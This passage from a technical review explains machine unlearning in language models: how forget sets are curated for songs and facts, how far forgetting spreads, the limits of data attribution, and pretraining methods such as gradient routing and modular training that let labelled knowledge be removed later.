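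A model can also retain more of a topic than its benchmark scores indicate. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) generated new text that a model becomes more likely to produce after training on the forget set, then altered it until it no longer closely resembled that set. They had models unlearn fantasy novels, toxic comments and biological weapons data, and compared several scores on the forget set with the same scores on the new text. In 61.1% of cases the averages differed by more than half a standard deviation, and usually the models had forgotten the new text less thoroughly. Half a standard deviation is a modest gap, and it doesn't show that a model would give useful help with a weapon. But the result means that good scores on the forget set can't establish that a model has forgotten related content.

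### How far forgetting should spread

Whether surviving facts count as a failure depends on what the model is meant to forget. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that a model should forget a target fact however it is asked for, but forget no other facts. By that rule, a model that forgets the five requested facts about an author and keeps the five omitted ones has succeeded. Kim and colleagues count the same result as a failure because their target is everything the model memorised about the author.

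Peleg and colleagues' test, SUITE, covers four topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. For each topic, it has 25 facts and three kinds of question. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question refers to "the disaster of January 1986" instead of naming Challenger. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal the answer to any of the questions or their rewordings.

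The first unlearning run used only direct questions about the disaster as the forget set, and questions about related topics, such as other shuttles, as the retain set. The first two result columns show the share of target facts the model still revealed, and the last two show its accuracy on facts it should keep.

| Method | Revealed, direct questions | Revealed, any question | Other facts about Challenger | More distant topics |
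|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 100% | 44% | 47.6% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 16% | 38.0% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 0% | 44.8% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% | 43.2% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 43.2% |

JensUn and its successor JensUn++ train the model to refuse questions about the target while matching its original answers to other questions. After unlearning with RMU, the model still revealed each target fact in response to at least one question, but it lost all the other facts about the shuttle that the test covered.

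In this experiment, unlike Kim and colleagues', forgetting spread to other facts about the same subject. The likely reason is that "Challenger" appeared in the forget questions but never in the retained ones, so a model could separate the two by reacting to that name. Most of the unlearned models even failed a question about how to spell "Challenger". In the TOFU test, gradient ascent had no retained questions to contrast with the requested ones, so the model may have been less likely to rely on a name as the signal.

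Most methods became more precise after the forget set gained reverse questions and the retained set gained questions about the shuttle and other uses of the word. The share of target facts that remained recoverable fell from 96% to 12% with NPO and from 12% to 0% with JensUn, but stayed at 100% with RMU. When JensUn++ unlearned all four topics in turn, accuracy on the closest legitimate facts averaged 38.7%, compared with 44.0% before unlearning.

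The same training would make unlearning less effective when the request is incomplete. If the developer wants to remove everything about a person but the request omits some facts, retained documents that mention the person train the model not to forget information just because the name appears. This makes the omitted facts easier for the model to retain. Removing every retained document that contains the name would avoid this, but it would also remove legitimate documents and miss any that refer to the person without naming them.

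A request can be incomplete even when it names every fact that the person wants removed. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, show that a model can often reconstruct a forgotten fact by reasoning from related ones. For example, if a person asks a model to forget their home town, the model may still work it out from the name of their local school. In their experiments, selectively unlearning such supporting facts made forgetting substantially deeper while preserving the model's general usefulness.

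## Language models: finding the passages behind a song or book

Someone who wants a model to stop reciting a song can usually give the developer a title and perhaps the lyrics. An unlearning method needs training examples, so the developer has to find the passages from which the model learned the words. Jha and colleagues call this step forget set curation. Their curators search a training corpus, whereas CONFS built its forget sets from the model's own answers.

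A curator A takes the requested works W, the model θ and a searchable corpus C, and returns a forget set F. An unlearning method U then updates the model, using F and some retained data R:

F = A(W, θ, C)

θ′ = U(θ, F, R)

The model should stop reproducing the requested text word for word but still identify who sang the song and describe what happens in it. This aim concerns only the model's output, so it leaves aside the dispute about what deletion means.

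### The corpus footprint

Jha and colleagues found lines from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file, a newspaper article about a flash mob, an answer to a programming question that used them as filler text, and a sandwich review. They define a work's "corpus footprint" as all the passages that could support a model's recitation of that work.

Exact matches provide an estimate of the footprint. Coverage at length N is the share of a work's words that lie inside a run of at least N words found in the corpus. In one of the training mixes for Olmo 3, an open family of models, coverage of "Never Gonna Give You Up" is 94.2% for runs of at least five words and 56.4% for runs of at least 25. The matches come from at least 147 documents.

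The second percentage is stronger evidence of copying. Five-word runs of ordinary English occur by chance, and 98.6% of the works that Jha and colleagues checked have at least one that appears in the same mix. But exact matching also misses many copied passages, since a different line break or capital letter prevents a match.

A work's footprint in a corpus grows in two ways. In outward diffusion, people copy, quote and discuss the work after its release. This can happen quickly. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on the last day of 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained the whole song in runs of at least 50 words. In inward diffusion, a new work reuses language that was already in the corpus. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, so about 20% of the song matches a corpus compiled before the song's release.

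Both kinds make it harder to separate target data from true retained data. If the forget set contains only the official lyrics, quotations of them elsewhere are false-retain data, but the article about the flash mob quotes only a few lines and is otherwise mostly harmless reporting. The 1910 poem is similar text that should be retained, but a search for text matching "Red Terror" would put it in the forget set.

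### Measuring recitation

Jha and colleagues built a benchmark, CleanSlate, from 4,616 songs on the Billboard charts between 1970 and 2025 and 50 books, most of them from the free library Project Gutenberg. They slide a window along each work, ten characters at a time. The first 100 characters of the window are the prompt, x, and the next 100 are the suffix, z, that the model might recite. The probability that it does so is

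p(z | x) = Π p(z_t | x, z_<t)

which multiplies the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given the text before it. A window counts as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001, or about one success in 1,000 attempts.

The threshold comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which used suffixes of 50 tokens. A suffix of that length passes only if the model gives each token a probability of about 87% on average. A suffix of 100 characters is roughly 25 tokens, so an average of about 76% is enough. The shorter test is easier to pass without memorisation, especially for repetitive songs. Two models gave high probabilities to parts of the chorus of The Weeknd's "Drive", although both predate the song. The prompt already contained nearly the same words as the suffix.

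Each request lists 50 works that the model can partly recite, meaning that at least 5% of each work's windows are extractable. Only 38 works qualified for the smallest model. A good result would make those windows unextractable and leave the extractable windows of all other works alone. CleanSlate also includes 12,088 factual questions about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, and six standard tests of general ability.

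### Searching for the lyrics

Jha and colleagues tried two search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Infini-gram finds the longest exact matches. Each search result supplies windows in the same format as the test, with at most 128 per work. The corpora come from the Olmo 3 project, so for the four other models they are only a substitute for the real training data.

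The main experiments use SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. With Jha and colleagues' settings, its loss on a forget-set window is

L = −log σ(2ℓ)

where ℓ is the model's average loss per token on the suffix and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). Minimising L raises ℓ, as gradient ascent does, but multiplies each step by 2σ(−2ℓ). This factor is 1 for text that the model recites perfectly and about 0.04 for ordinary prose with a loss of 2, so the push fades as the model forgets.

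The table shows the net percentage cut in extractable windows. The BM25 columns use a sample of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. The "own text" columns come from a second experiment, in which the forget set was the text of the requested works.

| Model | BM25, requested works | BM25, other works | Own text, requested works | Own text, other works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 43.1% | 30.8% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
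| Gemma-3-12B | 39.3% | 38.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 51.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-9B | 14.6% | 14.9% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 2.1% | 100.0% | 82.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.0% | 2.9% | 100.0% | 72.2% |
| Average | 21.4% | 23.4% | 99.4% | 86.3% |

With BM25, the works that nobody asked to suppress lost a slightly larger percentage of their extractable windows on average than the requested works. The difference in counts is larger because the benchmark contains so many other works. Llama lost about 170 of its 599 extractable windows in the requested works and about 5,700 of 11,130 in the others. Searching a different corpus or using Infini-gram hardly changed the averages.

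The 0.001 threshold may exaggerate the difference for Llama. A window with a probability of 0.0015 drops out of the count if its probability falls by a third, while one at 0.5 has to fall 500-fold. Jha and colleagues chose the requested works because the model recites them well, so their windows may start further above the threshold. The same rise in loss would then remove a larger share of the windows in other works. Even so, these results give no evidence that the search found passages specific to the requested songs.

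The harm from the lost recitation is also debatable. Most of the other works are songs too, and a company might want its model to stop reciting them. The result is still a failure of selectivity, and it would matter more if the other works were poems or speeches that the model is supposed to quote.

### Using the exact text

The second experiment tests whether the search was the only problem. Its "evaluation-aware" curator skips the corpus and puts every window of the requested works into the forget set. Jha and colleagues score the result on these same windows, so they treat this curator as a check on the benchmark, not a practical method. But a developer who has the lyrics could build nearly the same forget set, so the side effects matter in practice.

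Suppression of the requested works is almost complete, which shows that even the models that the search results barely affected can change. The amount of data explains only part of the improvement, and the content of the windows evidently matters too. For Llama, BM25 on the other training mix supplied 6,350 windows, about three-quarters as many as the evaluation-aware curator, but cut extraction by only 16.7%. SimNPO acts most strongly on text that the model already recites, so it may have had little effect on retrieved windows that were mostly surrounding prose or unfamiliar versions of the lyrics.

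The side effects were large. The other works lost 86.3% of their extractable windows on average, and accuracy on the factual questions fell by 6.5 percentage points. Qwen's accuracy on those questions fell from 34.7% to 12.8%, so unlearning removed much of its factual information about the works as well as their wording. General ability fell by 5.5 points on average, but the damage varied widely between models. Llama's score on a set of reasoning puzzles dropped from 64.6% to 27.0%, while the two Olmo models lost less than a point across the six tests.

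Jha and colleagues attribute the damage to other works partly to overlapping footprints. The retained data probably contributed too, because in every run it consisted of 1,646 passages from Wikipedia articles, and nothing in the training protected the lyrics of other songs. Jha and colleagues' definition also lets a curator choose the retained data, but they kept it fixed to isolate the effect of the forget set. Adding lyrics from other songs might have protected them, as Cheng and colleagues' adjacent set did for the other fish, but any lines quoted in those lyrics that were meant to be forgotten would go back into the training data.

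As in the coreset experiments, the models didn't train on the missed passages during unlearning, so training on false-retain data can't explain the poor results with BM25.

### The same passages with other unlearning methods

The forget sets that barely worked with SimNPO worked almost perfectly with another method. Jha and colleagues reused them with RMU and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself, with the copy's score for each correct token in the forget set lowered. The results below are averages over Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B.

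| Forget set | Method | Cut in requested works | Cut in other works | Change in general ability, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| BM25 search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| BM25 search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Works' own text | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Works' own text | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Works' own text | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

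Weak suppression with SimNPO therefore doesn't prove that a forget set is bad. The comparison isn't entirely fair to SimNPO, which made one pass over the forget set while the other methods made two. Its forget loss also had an eighth of the weight.

UNDIAL seems to make models stop reciting almost anything. With either forget set, works not named in the request lost about 84% of their extractable windows. After subtracting this general loss, as Kim and colleagues did for the fictional authors in TOFU, the effect specific to the requested works is about 15 points with BM25 and 16 with the works' own text. The search results worked nearly as well as the exact lyrics, but mainly because neither had much effect specific to those works. Unlearning a random set of unrelated songs would be a useful control, since it would show how much suppression occurs without any search.

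RMU's averages combine one badly damaged model, Llama, with two that barely changed. With the BM25 forget set, Llama's extraction fell by 97.0% on the requested works and 94.7% on the others, but its accuracy on school maths problems also fell, from 50.6% to about 2%. Llama could no longer recite songs because it had lost most of its general abilities.

The difference in general ability between SimNPO and UNDIAL is less stable than the table suggests. Jha and colleagues report that the gap persists when a request names 100 works, but their figures don't support this for these two methods. When the forget set was the works' own text, Llama's average change was −1.5 points with SimNPO and −1.2 with UNDIAL, and Qwen's was −0.6 and −1.3. Oddly, unlearning 100 works harmed Llama less than unlearning 50, when it lost 10.4 points with SimNPO. Repeated runs would show how much of this is chance.

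### Why matching text is a poor guide

A search for matching text can miss passages that the model learned from. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* deleted only exact copies of 50-token sequences from the training data and retrained the model, which could still complete about 40% of those sequences. The researchers checked a few of these at random and found near-copies of each in the training data.

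The same researchers also tried a stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared a run of five tokens with one of the sequences. Only about 1% of the completions survived, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, but the filter removed about 31% of the training text. It covered roughly 150,000 sequences at once, so a filter for one song would remove far less text, though most of that text would still be unrelated to the song.

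A language model can memorise a passage from near-copies almost as well as from exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted ten versions of a 100-token sequence in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a membership test ranked a planted sequence above one the model had never seen. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The test succeeded 90% of the time with ten exact copies and 87% when each copy after the first had four tokens replaced. With a single copy, it succeeded 59% of the time.

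Matches can also point to passages that had no effect, since a match shows only that the text was in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data within seconds, and describes them as places where the model *may* have learned the words.

Jha and colleagues are similarly careful about their own maps, which plot the number of corpus matches at each point in a work against the model's probability of reciting it. The two often peak together, particularly in choruses and famous quotations. The researchers call this "a diagnostic rather than a causal claim", because the number of matches can't establish whether a particular document caused the recitation. People often quote choruses, which adds matches, but choruses also repeat within the song, which makes the next line easy to predict from the prompt.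 Repetition can raise the probability even for a song the model wasn't trained on, as it did for "Drive".

### What data attribution would have to deliver

Data attribution tries to identify the training examples responsible for a model's behaviour. For forget set curation, the relevant quantity is the effect of removing a set of passages S from the training data D:

effect(S, z) = log p(z | x; trained on D) − log p(z | x; trained on D ∖ S)

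Removing a good forget set would have a large effect on every extractable window of the requested song and almost none on other works. The effect has to be measured for the whole set together, because the model can still reproduce a chorus after any single copy is removed, as with the address that appeared on six pages.

Retraining a large model for every candidate set is out of the question, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients. The usual score for a training document d and an output q is

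∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

This is the inner product from the first-order rule, corrected by a matrix H that describes how the slopes of the training loss change as the weights move. Even this takes too much computation for some systems. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a tool that retrieves passages with similar meaning instead, because computing the inverse of H is intractable at its scale.

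When researchers have managed to do the calculation, it has picked out different passages from those found by a text search. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared a text search, BM25, with a gradient method, TrackStar, on all 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated a given fact. But when they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. Many of TrackStar's passages didn't state the fact at all. For example, one passage it retrieved for a question about a man's native language said that he was born in Amsterdam.

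This test adds a passage to a trained model, but unlearning requires predicting how the model would behave without that passage in its training data. Another copy of a chorus may have little effect on a model that has already learned it thoroughly, even if the model learned the words from earlier copies.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a related weakness of gradient scores in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught a model that made-up functions each return a fixed value, then tested whether attribution methods could find the documents that stated each fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share that TRAK, a gradient method, recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%. BM25 did well throughout, but the functions' unique names made the text search easy.

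One cause is that a token's contribution to the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore contributes a hundredth of what it would without this factor. Songs are hard to trace both because memorised lyrics consist largely of such tokens and because the lyrics appear in many documents.

Yu and colleagues improved the scores by removing the factor. On a separate benchmark of real facts, they then ran the test that matters most for unlearning, which is to delete the highest-ranked documents and retrain the model. With the largest deletions, removing the factor increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, the strongest of the three methods they tried. This is encouraging, but the answers they scored were a single token long, much shorter than a chorus.

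If a developer saves compute by calculating gradient scores only for the results of a text search, the search could discard many of the documents that the gradient method would have ranked highly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another would rank higher. Text overlap correctly predicted the ranking by gradient scores less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

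Even accurate attribution would predict only what happens when a developer retrains the model without the passages. SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU instead push an existing model away from them, and the same passages had very different effects under each method. Jha and colleagues suggest choosing the forget set with the unlearning method in mind. A curator would then have to predict how using a given method on a given set of passages would affect both the requested song and the songs around it.

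## Training a model so that unlabelled harmful data can be removed later

A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can label some of the harmful passages and arrange the training so that what the model learns from them goes into a small set of reserved weights, which the developer deletes afterwards. This also removes what the model learned from unlabelled harmful passages, if it stored that in the same weights.

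### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed this approach. Ordinary training works out each weight's gradient by starting at the loss and moving backwards through the network, multiplying slopes along the way. Gradient routing adds a factor α to each connection, and the factor can differ from one training example to the next:

∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ α(v→u) · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v, summed over the units u that v feeds into

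Here v is the output of one unit, L is the loss, and the tilde marks a modified slope. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the signal, so the example can't change any weights through that connection. The factors affect only learning, so the model still uses the whole network to predict every example.

Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge in three steps, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate. First, they add new neurons to some layers of an untrained model. During training, they lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers for selected words in the labelled harmful text, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning from those words. Finally, they delete the new neurons and train briefly on retained data to repair the damage.

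One test of Expand, Route, Ablate used a 28-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. The data to be removed was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the total, and the share of these stories that carried a label varied between runs. The main comparison was with data filtering, which produces the request-only reference by training a model from scratch without the labelled stories. Whenever some labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, and the loss stayed higher after further training on 64 forest stories. However, the loss on other stories also rose, and rose more when more of the data was routed.

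### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call their explanation "absorption". Training on the labelled examples first creates useful features in the reserved weights. Those features then reduce the model's errors on similar unlabelled examples. Because little error is left to correct, training on the unlabelled examples does little to build the same features in the rest of the network.

The earlier linear model shows how this depends on similarity. Its weights are now the sum of a kept part w and a reserved part v, so the output is (w + v)·x, and the harmful behaviour is to output 1. All weights start at zero. Training on the labelled example, with features (1, 0), changes only v, which becomes (1, 0). Training on one unlabelled example then changes w and v equally until the output reaches 1.

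| Unlabelled example | Features | Output before training on it | Output after deleting v | Output with filtering instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Far | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1 |

In a real network, the kept weights far outnumber the reserved ones and could receive more than half of the correction. Even if they received all of it, they would learn only 0.1 from the near example, but could learn 0.9 from the far one. Real training also mixes labelled and unlabelled examples from the start, so the kept weights will learn something before the reserved ones have specialised.

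When a developer fine-tunes a finished model on the retained set, missed harmful examples that resemble the forget set help restore what unlearning removed. In routed training, this resemblance instead makes removal easier, because the reserved weights already predict those examples well.

The results for a competing design, DEMix, support this explanation. DEMix gives each category of text its own module, and only one module per layer is used for each prediction. The forest module therefore couldn't reduce the errors on unlabelled forest stories, so the ordinary module learned about forests. Deleting the forest module removed knowledge of forests only when every forest story had a label.

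Absorption can also extend to unlabelled words. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the activations that pass between layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

The effect was weaker in their largest test, which used a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and then retrained it on two biology documents. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the calculation lowered the biology figure only to 0.17, so the effect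 extended beyond the labelled tokens, but most of the initial damage was not specific to biology.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that disrupts the rest of the model less. Selective gradient masking reserves one of the 32 attention heads (components that move information between words) and 64 neurons in every layer. It treats three groups of training examples differently:

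| Examples | Reserved weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | Predict and learn | Predict only |
| Labelled harmless | Off | Predict and learn |
| Unlabelled | Predict and learn | Predict and learn |

The method switches off the reserved weights for some harmless examples during training, so that the model learns to work without those weights. It also calculates all the gradients normally before setting some to zero, whereas the original version blocks the backward signal inside the network, which distorts the gradients of other weights.

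In the first test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They hid the labels of varying shares of the Spanish stories. Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a few Spanish stories. Selective gradient masking declined more slowly and removed Spanish almost as well with 20% of the labels missing as with none. However, it slowed the learning of English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was about as good at English at the end of training as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through.

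To measure how much Spanish reached the kept weights, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus various amounts of Spanish, and defined

leakage = (Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

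These figures may be somewhat too low, because deleting weights can give Spanish words such tiny probabilities that the loss overstates how much the model has forgotten. Shilov and colleagues correct for this elsewhere by adjusting each word's overall probability, but not in the leakage measurements.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly, in a model trained with complete labels. When they gave it Spanish text without masking, the reserved weights received much larger updates, relative to their size, than the others. But the kept weights received updates of similar size from Spanish and English. If absorption explains the low leakage, the direction of the updates must matter as well as their size, as the researchers suggest.

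### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a second, more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels applied to whole articles, so the biology in articles about medicine or chemistry was unlabelled. They compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

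The table shows the compute penalty for each group of subjects. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less training. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
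| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on other subjects because the training time freed by filtering went to those subjects. Masking's penalty is usually given as 5% or 6% of training compute, which leaves out the much larger loss in related subjects.

Absorption probably isn't the only reason for the low biology score. Even before deletion, the masked model had an 85% compute penalty on biology, so it had never learned the subject well. Labelled biology articles could change only a small part of the network, which may have been too small to learn from them efficiently. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version with more reserved neurons and fewer blocked updates. That model's biology penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards, so it learned much more biology, but deletion removed less than filtering did.

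The removal was hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues trained each model further on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model on biology. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology, the same as the strictly filtered model, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. A model unlearned with RMU after normal training needed only 13 million. The masked model took slightly longer than the weakly filtered one partly because it was a slightly worse model overall. It took about as long as a weakly filtered model with the same level of general knowledge.

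### When half the labels are missing

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in a larger project, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a language model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Their method, GRAM, is meant to let a company switch a subject on for some users and off for others.

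In one experiment with 400-million-parameter models, half the training data had its labels removed. GRAM trained on the unlabelled half with every module active, while filtering treated it all as harmless. Each model's score was its "compute ratio", the fraction of ordinary training that would reach the same loss. After deletion, GRAM scored 0.60 on the specialised subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering scored 0.99.

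This is a clear advantage over filtering, but a model at 0.60 still predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model that is 60% of the way through training. Some of that ability is unavoidable, because general text teaches grammar and common words that also help in predicting scientific papers. Roland and colleagues had to shrink both the modules and the shared part of the network to get good performance in this experiment.

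The Spanish test was a fairly easy case for absorption because it hid labels at random. This left labelled examples of every common kind of text, so most of the missed text closely resembled something in the forget set. A classifier would tend to miss unusual text, such as a discussion of a virus in slang or code words, which could be more like the far example in the linear model than the near one. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors as an open question.

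### The case for a better filter

Plain filtering can also work well with an imperfect classifier. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier rated individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could remove a medical phrase and keep the text around it.

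The classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents. F1 combines precision and recall, and if the two were equal, the classifier missed about 11% of the medical tokens. Even so, the largest model trained with those tokens filtered did no better on medical text than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was less effective, equivalent to about a 30-fold cut in compute. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

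The missed tokens must have taught these models much less than ordinary medical text would have, since a tenth of the medical text should have been enough for them to learn a lot. Many of the missed tokens were probably borderline words, whereas each missed Spanish story was a complete passage of Spanish. The 7,000-fold figure may also be too high. Rathi and Radford used the same procedure to label the classifier's training data and to remove non-medical tokens from the test text, so a kind of medical language that the procedure overlooked could be missing from the test too. The exam results don't have this problem.

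Rathi and Radford agree that filtering is highly sensitive to labelling errors. They propose lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removes more text, which can make even a poor classifier effective if the developer trains for long enough. However, a lower threshold also removes more harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that one classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous, and using it removed more than 8% of the training data.

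Filters can also miss harmful documents before the classifier runs. To save computation, the pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) first searches for blocked keywords and sends only documents with at least two of them to the classifier. A harmful document with fewer than two therefore stays in the training data, however good the classifier is.

It isn't settled whether missed items matter more in larger models. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters, because research on poisoned data found that the number of malicious samples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that their filter, despite its errors, worked better as models grew. The data may explain the difference, since poisoned samples, unlike missed medical tokens, are designed to teach one rule efficiently. Rathi and Radford's result is more relevant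 to a developer worried about ordinary text on a dangerous subject.

GRAM has had the largest scaling test of any method of this kind, on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It performed close to filtering at every size, but no labels were missing in that test. The experiment with missing labels used only 400-million-parameter models, so the fall in leakage that Shilov and colleagues saw in much smaller models has not been tested at the billion-parameter scale.

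### Deciding before training starts

These methods can remove only what the developer planned to remove. A virology module, for example, can't be used to delete a song or a person's address. Adding more modules helps to some extent. On a set of children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from four to 20 with little effect on the other stories, although removal became slightly weaker. They also cite concurrent work by Ghosal and colleagues that isolates many individual facts, but the developer still has to identify those facts before training.

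Starting partway through training seems to work much less well. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on Wikipedia, applying selective gradient masking to the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They measured how far apart each model's representations of biology and other subjects were. Most of the separation appeared when the masked share rose from 40% to 60%, so a developer who starts after 60% of ordinary training would miss most of the benefit. Finished models are harder still. Schoepf and colleagues' REM adds removable neurons to finished models, but they tested it on small image classifiers.

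Wybitul and colleagues also found signs of absorption. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment drifted away from the unrelated articles, even though training treated both groups alike. They suspect the model was separating out the unlabelled biology in those articles. The drift could have other causes, and the support isn't fully independent because Wybitul also worked on the original gradient routing paper.

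For their main result, Wybitul and colleagues left the reserved weights in place and applied three standard unlearning methods to each model. With two of the methods, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on retained text as the ordinary model did for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, the difference was small. Training a model this way for a broad category could therefore make later unlearning within that category less damaging, even if the developer doesn't delete the whole module. However, the researchers gave the unlearning methods all the labelled biology articles, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would hold with an incomplete forget set.

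Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate cleanly. Making a vaccine and making a weapon draw on much of the same biology, so a module that absorbs knowledge of one could also absorb some knowledge of the other. Roland and colleagues haven't tested how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't used GRAM in its production models. Deletion also can't stop a user from pasting the missing information into a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with filtering.
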